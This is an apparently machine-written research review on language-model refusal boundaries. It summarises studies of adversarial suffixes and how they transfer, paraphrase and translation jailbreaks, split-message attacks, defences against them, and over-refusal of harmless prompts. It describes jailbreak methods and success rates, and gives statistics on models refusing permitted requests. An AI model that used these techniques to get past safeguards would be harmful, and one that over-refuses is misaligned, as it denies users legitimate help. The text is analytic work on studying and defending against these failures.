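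This account may describe what causes the push, so the two accounts may both be right. If the suffix crowds out the request, little information about harm reaches the final token, and the refusal component there should be low. But the accounts suggest different repairs. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the last tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size, without first identifying which text was a suffix. On a set of attacks that had worked 60% of the time, success fell to 9% in Gemma 2 2B, 16% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 points.

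### What researchers had learned from image classifiers

Transfer first attracted attention in image recognition. A change too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel a picture, and other networks often mislabel the same altered picture. One explanation was that different networks have boundaries in nearly the same places. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) plotted the boundaries of several image models on the same plane and found that they aligned well.

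*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between the boundaries of pairs of models that recognized handwritten digits. For most pairs, this distance was smaller than the distance from a typical image to either boundary. A change only slightly larger than the minimum needed to fool one model would therefore usually fool the other.

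They also looked for mutually perpendicular changes that each fooled a model. For two simple networks, they found an average of 44 per image that fooled the first, of which about 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2. As with cones of refusal directions, many perpendicular directions do not imply as many separate weaknesses. The search selected changes that were partly aligned with *g*, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. If each change must have a cosine similarity of at least *α* with *g*, up to 1/*α*² perpendicular changes are possible. With *α* = 0.2, up to 25 perpendicular changes can exploit the same gradient.

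The closest parallel to a suffix that works on many requests is a single change that fools a network on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) attributed this to correlations between different parts of the boundary. For most natural images, the shortest path across the boundary, which is perpendicular to it, seemed to lie within a small set of common directions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) added that the boundary curves in a similar way along such directions around many images. Many inputs can therefore share a vulnerable direction even when the boundary is curved.

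In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced transfer to the data instead. They argued that images contain patterns that help predict the correct label but that people don't notice, and that a small change to an image can reverse these patterns. Networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns and so share the weakness. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. The altered images all looked mislabelled to a person, yet a network trained on them correctly classified 44% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The network designs that learned most from the altered images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

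None of this guarantees that a particular attack will transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a version of the digit task on which attacks failed to transfer between two kinds of model, even though both kinds were vulnerable. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that an altered image transfers only if it and the original lie on opposite sides of the second model's boundary. Two boundaries can be similar overall and still differ near that image.

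A recent experiment on language models gives the data a smaller role than Ilyas and colleagues' explanation might suggest. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. These came from 25 collections of training data, with three separate pretraining runs on each and two rounds of the same safety training per run. The researchers sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and calculated how closely the models agreed on which prompts worked:

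| What two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing data added only 0.03, while sharing a pretraining run added 0.17. The last row is still high, so much of what makes a jailbreak effective is common to all these models. Their similar designs and identical safety training may explain some of this overlap. Some jailbreak templates also work well against any model, and some requests are easy to get answered. When Chang and colleagues removed these two effects from a subset of the prompts, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.21 to 0.53. The remaining weaknesses, which involve particular combinations of template and request, are therefore largely specific to the individual run. These prompts were written jailbreaks rather than suffixes, and much larger models might behave differently.

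### Transfer between models is often poor

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also tried suffixes made for Llama 3.2 on Qwen, and the reverse. Llama's suffixes worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's worked on Llama. The push and connectivity again predicted success when Llama's suffixes were used on Qwen, but too few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama to find any pattern. A suffix may need a stronger push to defeat a model with stronger refusal training, and that push would be more than enough for a model with weaker training.

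Early results suggested that adversarial suffixes transferred reliably between models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes made on small open models also worked on leading commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the approach with 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. On average, the suffixes did not raise the rate of harmful answers in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one of the Starling 7B models. Suffixes made for Llama 2 7B did not transfer even to Llama 2 13B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

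The resistant models were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers, while the more vulnerable ones were trained only to imitate examples. The resistant models were also hard to attack directly, with an average gain of 4 percentage points on Llama 2 13B. Suffixes may therefore transfer poorly to them more because they are generally robust to this search than because their weaknesses lie in different places. Meade and colleagues made only three suffixes per set of source models, and they don't claim that transferable suffixes cannot exist.

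Attacks through images transfer even less. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models that accept both images and text, and rarely found an image that worked on models other than those it was made for. Images transferred partially between models that started from identical weights. The paper suggests that the search can vary an image so freely that it may settle on something specific to one model.

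Refusal seems more similar across models than these failures imply. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) translated a refusal direction from one model's activation space into another's and ablated it there. Translating from Mamba, a model without attention, to Mistral raised attack success to 60%, compared with 27% for a random direction. But this method needs a fitted map between the two spaces. A suffix is transferred without one, so it affects the second model's activations only through how that model processes its tokens. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) links transfer to how similarly two models represent the same inputs, which it measures by checking whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both.

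### Repairs can transfer too

If many suffixes exploit the same weak side, strengthening it should also stop suffixes the developer has never seen. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to refuse requests with suffixes of a fixed length, then attacked it with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered attack success by at least 30% in every setting. It also nearly always stopped suffixes from two other search methods, but results against two more were less consistent.

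The paper also proves a result for a much simpler model, a one-layer network that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples. If *M*(train) and *M*(test) are the numbers of corrupted examples in training and in the attack, the upper limit on the model's error depends on

√*M*(test) / *M*(train)

An attack four times as long would then need training examples only twice as long. In the real models, this ratio predicted success well for new suffixes from the same search used in training, but much less consistently for suffixes from other searches.

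The same repair also made other kinds of attack less successful, to varying degrees. Success for an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction fell from 76% to 0% in Vicuna 7B and from 89% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, it fell only from 84% to 42% in Vicuna and from 71% to 25% in Qwen, and longer training suffixes brought no clear improvement. Fu and colleagues found that the general quality of the models' answers declined, but they did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the wider protection could therefore come from a lower threshold for refusing.

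*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* tested a defence that puts one example of an attack and a refusal in front of every prompt, using the example that worked best on a given model. Across 82 models, an example chosen for one model protected another less well the more the two models' ordinary answers differed. Examples chosen on three representative models gave at least 93% of the protection available from all 23 models used for development. But on the models for which the examples were chosen, compliance with harmless prompts also fell, from 73% to 41% by one measure. On new attacks, the defence reduced harmful answers no more than it reduced answers to harmless prompts.

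Defenders can also look for a suffix's effect on the model's activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector that compares a prompt's activations with the refusal direction at every layer and flags unusual patterns. Such a detector doesn't need a list of known suffixes, but it could miss an attack that leaves the activations' component along the refusal direction unchanged.

Developers who pretrain a new model can rely less on what they learned about the old model's weaknesses. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates remained the most effective in 67% of comparisons after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. Fixing the old model's worst weakness may therefore not fix the new model's.

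## Asking the same thing in different words, and asking it twice

Few people would ever type an adversarial suffix. After a refusal, most would rephrase the request or send it again. Rephrasing tests whether prompts with the same meaning fall on the same side of the refusal boundary. Sending the same prompt again tests how close it is to that boundary.

The two tests pick up different kinds of variation. Suppose someone chooses one wording at random from a group of paraphrases, sends it once and notes whether the model complies. If *p* is the compliance probability of a wording and *p̄* is the average of *p* over the group, the variance of the outcome is

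*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

If *p* is the probability that the model complies with a given wording, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance due to random sampling of answers, and the variance of *p* is the part due to wording. When every wording in a group has *p* = 0.5, all the variance comes from sampling, because the whole group lies in a wide band around the boundary. When half the wordings have *p* = 0 and half have *p* = 1, all the variance comes from wording, because the boundary runs sharply between close neighbours. The model complies half the time in both cases, so sending each wording once can't distinguish them.

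### Harmless prompts in clusters

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a collection called ParaGuard to find models that answer one wording of a harmless request and refuse another. They drew 2,000 prompts from three public test collections and generated five paraphrases of each. Some paraphrases changed the vocabulary or the level of formality, some made keywords milder or harsher, and some rewrote the whole request. Each one had to pass three automatic filters:

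- **Meaning:** a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, according to a small model that turns sentences into vectors.
- **Wording:** a character overlap of at most 0.90 with the original, to exclude trivial edits.
- **Risk:** a score between 0.30 and 0.70 from a combination of three classifiers, which look for toxicity, hate speech and unsafe content in general.

The models received 10,724 prompts, each wrapped in the same safety instruction and run once at temperature zero. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't".

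For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues then looked up the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They gave each pair a confusion score:

score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is how much the vectors for the two prompts' tokens differ, and probability shift is how differently the model predicts those tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and the contrast is the difference in perplexity between the two prompts, rescaled from 0 to 1. A refused prompt's Confusion Index is the average over its five pairs. A model's Confusion Index is the mean over all its refused prompts, and its Confusion Rate is the share of those prompts that score 0.75 or more.

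| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index (standard deviation) | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 (0.028) | 50.13% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 (0.038) | 40.88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 (0.033) | 6.10% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 (0.034) | 0.40% |

Mistral refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 refused 500, yet Mistral's Confusion Rate was a hundred times higher. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one has a much less stable boundary.

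### How much of the gap is real

The threshold creates most of that hundredfold difference. The two Confusion Indexes are 0.067 apart, a little under two standard deviations, and 0.75 happens to lie just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's. If the scores followed bell curves with the published means and standard deviations, other thresholds would give very different comparisons:

| Threshold | Mistral 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
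|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 37% | 0.9% |
| 0.70 | 83% | 19% |
| 0.65 | 99% | 72% |

The top row is close to the published rates, so the Confusion Rate adds little to the mean and the spread. The models differ, but the size of the difference depends on where the threshold is.

It's also unclear whether a higher score means a more ragged boundary. Two nearly identical prompts, one refused and one answered, would be the clearest sign of raggedness, yet they would score close to zero because their tokens and perplexities would hardly differ. Anonto and colleagues did find that scores rise slightly with the similarity of the sentences, so the score doesn't simply measure distance. But its largest component depends on the smallest and largest perplexity differences in the data, so a single extreme pair could shift every other score.

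The filters can also let through prompts that differ in meaning. A similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose enough that two sentences on the same topic can pass even if they ask for different things, and so can a sentence and its negation. The five neighbours can come from any cluster, so for Llama 2 13B, which refused most of the collection, the nearest answered prompt may not be a paraphrase at all. The risk filter removes prompts that look clearly safe or clearly dangerous, so some of the remaining refusals may be reasonable. Phrase matching also mislabels some answers.

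For Mistral, Anonto and colleagues found more confusion among low-risk prompts worded closely to the original than among riskier-looking prompts (59.4% against 27.8%). They infer that refusals near risky wording are more coherent. But these rates come from only about 32 and 18 refusals. Another low-risk group, whose paraphrases shared fewer characters with the originals, had a rate of 27.3%, so the rate seems to vary more with overlap in wording than with risk.

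A more direct measure would be the number of clusters in which a model refuses some wordings and answers others. The total number of refusals doesn't determine this. Mistral's 499 refusals could fill about 93 clusters completely, which would mean a very orderly boundary, or be spread over 499 clusters with one refusal in each.

### The same prompt, twenty times

For each prompt, Larsen collected 20 answers, using five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random draws) at each of four temperatures. The Safety Stability Index of a prompt is the share of these answers that have the most common label (refusal, partial answer or compliance):

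SSI = (number of answers with the most common label) / 20

If there were only two labels, the SSI would be the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of compliance. An SSI below 0.8, which Larsen calls unstable, would then mean that *p* is between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, which is a reasonable definition of the band around the boundary.

Between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts changed label at least once, but only 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts had an SSI below 0.8, so many of those that changed had labels that mostly agreed. The share of prompts that change at least once depends heavily on the number of samples. If a prompt has a 5% chance of an unusual label on each answer, its labels will differ in 64% of sets of 20 answers, but in only 23% of sets of five.

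Some of the changes come from sampling. When only the seed varied, 5.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's prompts changed label at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature 1. Gemma 3 12B's share rose from 4.9% to 12.6%. Responses varied even at temperature zero, probably because of rounding differences in parallel computation. Llama gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

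Other label changes come from the judge. When Larsen compared pairs of identical answers, the judge's labels disagreed on 0.44% of Llama's pairs and 3.61% of Qwen 2.5's. If these inconsistencies were spread evenly across all answers, about 4% of Llama's prompts and 31% of Qwen's would get at least one inconsistent label in 20. In the actual measurements, 27.3% of Llama's prompts and 26.3% of Qwen's changed label. Most of Llama's changes therefore seem to come from the model, while judge noise could explain many of Qwen's.

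Random slips at these rates would almost never affect five or more labels out of 20, so the SSI is better evidence of a real band. Judge errors can still affect it, because judges probably slip most often on ambiguous answers. Counting only answers on which two judges agreed reduced the share of Llama and Qwen 2.5 prompts that changed label from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen notes, this filter may also discard real variation, so the difference does not measure judge noise.

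The remaining variation reflects where each prompt lies relative to the refusal boundary. Larsen reports that prompts that models comply with more often are less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Much of this correlation follows from how stability is defined, since a prompt that a model nearly always refuses is stable by definition.

Estimating a prompt's position takes more samples than most tests use. Near *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 with five samples, 0.11 with 20 and 0.07 with 50. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

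More samples also give a crude judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), unchanged harmful prompts rarely succeeded on a single try, but measured success was much higher over 100 tries. It reached 100% when judged by phrase matching, partly because incoherent answers contain no refusal phrases and so were counted as successes.

### Copyright and self-harm

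Instability was very uneven across topics. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and compared topics for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Topic | Prompts | Mean SSI | Share with SSI below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

These figures imply that about 100 of this model's roughly 125 unstable prompts concerned copyright. The shares are only approximate, since the implied counts for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to 132, which is more than the total, perhaps because some prompts matched the keywords for two topics.

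Copyright requests also account for nearly all of this model's full compliance. It fully complied in 45.9% of its answers to those requests and 5.9% of its answers overall, and both percentages work out to about 1,030 answers. On other topics, it must therefore have switched mostly between refusals and partial answers.

The refusal boundary may be less clear for song lyrics than for weapons. A short quotation may be lawful where a full text is not, and a model that remembers a text badly may produce something that is hard to classify as compliance. Larsen suggests that instability is greatest where the definition of harm is ambiguous. The self-harm result fits this explanation, but it comes from only 15 prompts.

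### What the request asks for

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) reworded prompts that models had refused and compared results across topics. He started with 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 refused and 65 that GPT-4o refused, mostly about malicious software, and tried 25 variations of each. The variations gave the model a role, changed the level of detail, added limits, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. He labelled the 3,274 answers by hand.

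GPT-4.1 refused 94.7% of the prompt variations and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. GPT-4.1 fully or partially answered at least one variation for 31.8% of its prompts, and GPT-4o did so for 27.7%. If every prompt had been equally vulnerable, the same refusal rates would have produced at least one such answer for about 74% of GPT-4.1's prompts and 67% of GPT-4o's. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, and both models refused every variation of the typical prompt.

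The kind of output requested seemed to matter more than the style of the variation:

| Output requested | GPT-4.1 answered at least partly | GPT-4o answered at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as a ransom note | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Code that records keystrokes | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Other or mixed | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

The top row may be based on a single prompt. Its rates of 24.0% and 16.0% equal 6 and 4 of one prompt's 25 variations, although several prompts could also produce them. Heverin also ran each variation only once, so the results can't separate the effect of wording from chance. A variation that asks for a general description instead of working details changes the request itself, so some of these answers may have been appropriate.

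Jordan deliberately changed the requested output. He took 265 cases in which a production model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered a harmless or controversial prompt that asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. He had the prompts rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten prompts on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. The experiment had no control that changed the wording but kept the requested output the same.

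Phrasing can have a large effect even when the aim stays the same. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested Gemma 4 31B on 647 harmful requests, trying each phrasing eight times. The model answered 12 of the requests at least once when the aim was stated bluntly, and 340 when it was only implied.

### Equivalent requests in different structures

Paraphrases stay within one language and one message. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, considered larger changes of form that should also leave the meaning intact. Examples are translating a request, splitting it over several messages, or putting its words in a picture. (Rewriting a request in the past tense, which comes up later, is another.)

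Suppose a rule *M* pairs every input with an equivalent one, such as its translation. A system is *M*-link safe if a safe response to either input guarantees a safe response to the other. Broomfield and colleagues consider the problem solved when a system is *M*-link safe for every reasonable *M*. Like other measures of safety, this one needs a separate check for over-refusal.

None of the tested models came close to meeting it, though all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10% of requests in English, 24% in Welsh and 8% in Tamil. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 1%, 6% and 18%. Two Gemini 1.5 models gave harmful answers to 2–3% of requests in English and to none in Welsh or Tamil. Low rates in the rarer languages don't necessarily mean the models refused well, because they correctly understood fewer than half of the text instructions in those languages.

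Splitting a request over several messages raised the average success rate only slightly, from 21.0% to 24.1%. But the two forms often succeeded on different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message.

Some of the difference between split and single-message requests may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If every request has a 0.5 probability of compliance in both forms and a tester tries each form once, about a third of the requests that succeed at all will succeed only when split, and another third only as a single message. Chance would produce about equal numbers of each, however, so the lopsided result for Claude 3 Opus is evidence of a real difference between the forms.

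Posing a proposition as a question and then affirming it restores its meaning, but the prompt can still differ from a direct statement inside the model. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) selected 13 cases in which a model refused the direct statement but not the affirmed question. Restoring the internal difference between the two versions brought back refusal in 12 of them.

If a model treats equivalent inputs differently, one solution is to convert them all to the form it handles best. Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction, checked whether GPT-4o refused that version, and passed on the original only if it did not. On the two image attacks that had worked best, the success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. A widely used alternative, NeMo Guardrails, reduced attack success to 7% but refused 42% of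 harmless inputs. The rewriting step needs no examples of a particular attack, but it depends on the rewriting model understanding the disguised input.

### Harmless requests near the boundary

Over-refusal is an error on the harmless side of the same boundary. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, plotted the final-layer activations of harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The mistakenly refused prompts formed their own cluster, often near the border between the other two groups.

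A two-dimensional plot can show only roughly which prompts are near each other. The final layer also mostly reflects what the model is about to write, so prompts that the model tends to refuse would lie close to harmful ones there, even if earlier layers had represented them as harmless.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) plotted how Llama 2 7B represented prompts at each layer. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that the model refused were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. This fits the finding of Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

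They trace the overlap to training. For a harmless prompt that looks harmful, let

*m* = log *P*(refusal) − log *P*(helpful answer)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to a particular response. A training step changes the model's weights along a gradient, the direction that most improves the target response. The gradients for harmful examples were similar to one another. They also pointed more towards refusing the lookalike prompt than towards answering it. When that holds, a small step that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests also raises *m*, even though no example in that step tells the model to refuse the harmless one.

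*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) identified harmless wording in harmful training examples that can become a refusal trigger, a cue that makes refusal more likely by itself. For instance, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes "can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the entire request with a refusal, so the model can come to associate those phrases with refusal too.

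To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training example while keeping everything else. An instruction to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet legally and retrieve them. They then rephrased these harmless prompts in three ways, each further from the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 8B without refusal training refused the harmless prompts before and after training on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples.

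| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Lightly rephrased | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Refusals declined gradually as the prompts became less similar to the training examples. Even the least similar group had a high refusal rate, so these cues extend well beyond exact phrases.

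Training the model to answer such prompts reduced the problem. When 248 of them replaced about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples in the training data, the refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2% on a difficult set of harmless prompts and from 95.8% to 1.0% on school mathematics questions. But compliance on three sets of harmful requests rose from between 0 and 1.4% to between 2.1% and 8.0%.

Grammar can also cue a refusal. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the model refused 100% of harmful requests worded as commands and 98% of those worded as statements. These two forms also led to the most refusals of harmless prompts, at 25% for commands and 30% for statements. They therefore seem to lower the model's threshold for refusing rather than help it recognize harm.

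### One word at a time

The cleanest way to test whether a model treats nearly identical prompts alike is to change a single word and sample the answers repeatedly. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models of up to 27 billion parameters, with ten answers per prompt. They took harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym that had no association with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. The replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method had marked as unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

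Most changes of wording have little effect on refusal, but a few have a large effect. A flat boundary in activation space would produce this pattern, because most rewordings would move the activations parallel to the boundary and only some would move them across it.

Zhang and colleagues tested that connection. They appended 24 harm-related words, such as "bomb", to 96 prompts, and compared each with a neutral word of similar length, such as "garden". They used the average difference in activations as a direction. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations for unedited prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. On other prompts and words, how far an inserted word moved the activations along this direction predicted the change in refusal, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.77 across the models. Some changes in refusal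 that look erratic from the wording alone therefore follow a pattern in the activations, though in several models much of the variation remains unexplained.

### Wide bands and sharp edges

A smooth boundary could mean that the probability of compliance passes through a wide band of intermediate values, or that it never changes much between similar prompts. Repeating a prompt measures the width of the band, and rewording it measures the change between similar prompts. The evidence differs by topic.

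For copyright requests, the band is wide, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these prompts lie well inside it, and resending one unchanged often gets a different kind of answer. Larsen did not test reworded versions, so the answers could also depend on phrasing.

Self-harm requests in Larsen's data and requests for malware code in Heverin's appear to lie far inside the refusing region, since resampling and ordinary rewording had little effect on refusals. We can infer little from this about the boundary's shape for these topics, because the tests never reached it and both groups of prompts may be very small.

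Harmless requests with alarming wording provide the best evidence for sharp edges. In Jordan's tests of production models, at most 15% of refused prompts got both refusals and answers in four more tries. A prompt with *p* = 0.5 would do so 87.5% of the time, so few of the prompts can have been near the middle of the band. Changing one word sometimes changed the outcome in the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. However, these were different models from Jordan's, and an average drop of 28 points could mean that 28% of the prompts switched completely or that all of them shifted by 28 points.

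The same ambiguity affects the gradual decline that Xue and colleagues found. If each prompt switched abruptly from refusal to compliance, but at a different distance from its training example, the average would still fall smoothly.

Sensitivity to wording also depends on the model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) rephrased two opening statements that gave a legal reason for a request. Llama refused about equally often with either phrasing (11 and 12 times out of 200 for one statement, 15 and 16 for the other). For Apertus, another open model, rephrasing raised the number of refusals from 34 to 57 for one statement and from 29 to 55 for the other.

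Sampling every prompt in a set of carefully checked paraphrase clusters 20 to 50 times would measure, for the same requests, how much refusal varies between paraphrases and between repeated samples of one prompt. It would still not allow us to calculate the boundary's box dimension, which measures how quickly detail appears at finer scales. That calculation requires neighbours at ever smaller distances, and two different prompts must differ by at least one token.

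## Fractal boundaries between successful and failed training

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, examined the boundary between training runs that succeed and runs that fail. He kept finding new detail at finer and finer scales, which is characteristic of a fractal. He could look this closely because two learning rates, unlike two prompts, can be as close together as a computer's arithmetic allows. If a refusal boundary had the same structure, looking more closely at any stretch of it would keep revealing new pockets of compliance.

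### A training run at every point

The network in the experiment is tiny, with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units, one output and 272 weights. Sohl-Dickstein trained it on 272 random examples by gradient descent, which repeats one small change to the weights *W*:

*W* ← *W* − *η* *g*(*W*)

Here *g*(*W*) is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the error fastest, and *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is too large, each step overshoots and the weights can grow without limit. The two layers had separate learning rates, so each pair of rates is a point on a plane. For each point, he trained the network for 500 or 1,000 steps from the same starting weights, then coloured the point blue if training converged and red if it diverged.

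Each image has 4,096 × 4,096 points and so records nearly 17 million training runs. Sohl-Dickstein doubled the magnification about 50 times, retraining the network from scratch at every point of each new image. The border between blue and red stayed intricate across a more than ten-billion-fold range of scales. In a blog post about the experiment, he explains that the zoom ended where numbers with about 16 digits were too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring points. He adds that the best learning rates usually lie close to this border, because larger steps train a network faster until they make it diverge.

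He chose by hand where to zoom, and he points out that parts of the border can't be fractal. For example, when the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the last layer trains, which amounts to ordinary linear regression.

### Why repetition produces fine detail

Many famous fractals come from repeatedly applying a rule to its own output. The Mandelbrot set uses *z* ← *z*² + *c*, starting from *z* = 0. With *c* = −1, *z* alternates between −1 and 0, while *c* = 1 gives 1, 2, 5, 26 and ever larger numbers. Since *c* can be any complex number, its possible values form a plane, and the boundary between the values of *c* for which *z* stays bounded and those for which it grows forever is fractal.

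Newton's method, a procedure for solving equations, makes it easier to see where the detail comes from. The equation *z*³ = 1 has three complex solutions, and the method looks for one by repeating

*z* ← *z* − (*z*³ − 1) / (3*z*²)

Suppose we colour each starting point by the solution it leads to. The rule divides by *z*², so it sends points near zero very far away, for example 0.010 to about 3,333 and 0.011 to about 2,755. Points on different sides of zero can move in different directions and end at different solutions, so even a tiny disc around zero contains all three colours. The same is true around every point that reaches zero after one or more steps, so distorted copies of the pattern around zero appear all along the boundary.

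Gradient descent also applies a rule repeatedly, and *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) proved that it can produce a fractal border between successful and failed training. The paper studied a simple training problem, finding two vectors whose product equals a target number, and traced the fractal to folding. One training step can stretch a region of possible weights and fold it over so that it covers the original region several times. If the border runs through that region, one step maps several separate pieces of the border each onto the whole border, so each piece is a distorted copy of the whole.

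### Box dimension and the cost of an error

To measure the detail, we can lay a grid of square boxes with sides of length *e* over the image and count the boxes that the boundary passes through, *N*(*e*). The box dimension is

*D* = limit of log *N*(*e*) / log(1/*e*) as *e* shrinks to zero

Halving the size of the boxes doubles the count for a smooth curve, so *D* = 1, and quadruples it for a filled area, so *D* = 2. A fractal boundary in a plane usually has a dimension between 1 and 2. With *D* = 1.55, halving the box size multiplies the count by 2^1.55, or about 2.9. Sohl-Dickstein ran six versions of the experiment and found dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, each the median over all the images in a zoom.

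The dimension also determines how much better measurement improves prediction. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) studied systems with several possible final states and defined an exponent for this purpose. Let *f*(*e*) be the share of points whose outcome an error of size *e* could change. As Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán (2022) explain in *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy*, this share shrinks as

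*f*(*e*) ∝ *e*^*α*, with *α* = (dimension of the space) − *D*

The number *α* is the uncertainty exponent, and in a plane it equals 2 − *D*.

Suppose an error of 0.01 in the learning rates leaves the outcome in doubt for 20% of the points in an image. If the boundary is smooth, *α* = 1, and ten times more precision cuts this share to 2%. If *D* = 1.55, *α* = 0.45, and the same improvement divides the share by only 10^0.45 ≈ 2.8, leaving about 7%. Reaching 2% would take about 170 times the original precision.

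The table applies this formula to Sohl-Dickstein's six versions. Tanh and ReLU are activation functions, which transform the value of each hidden unit. Tanh squeezes that value between −1 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

| Version of the experiment | Box dimension | Ten times more precision divides the doubtful share by |
|---|---|---|
| No activation function | 1.17 | 6.8 |
| ReLU | 1.20 | 6.3 |
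| Tanh, a single training example | 1.41 | 3.9 |
| Tanh, batches of 16 examples | 1.55 | 2.8 |
| Tanh, all examples at every step | 1.66 | 2.2 |
| Tanh, varying the average starting weight and one learning rate | 1.98 | 1.05 |

In the last version, extra precision hardly helps. Sohl-Dickstein was surprised to find a fractal in the small-batch version, because the random choice of examples changes the rule at every step and might have blurred the fine detail.

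### How little it takes

A fractal boundary doesn't require a neural network. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, used gradient descent to minimize a function of one number, a parabola with a ripple added:

*f*(*x*) = *x*² + *a* cos(2π*x*/*λ*)

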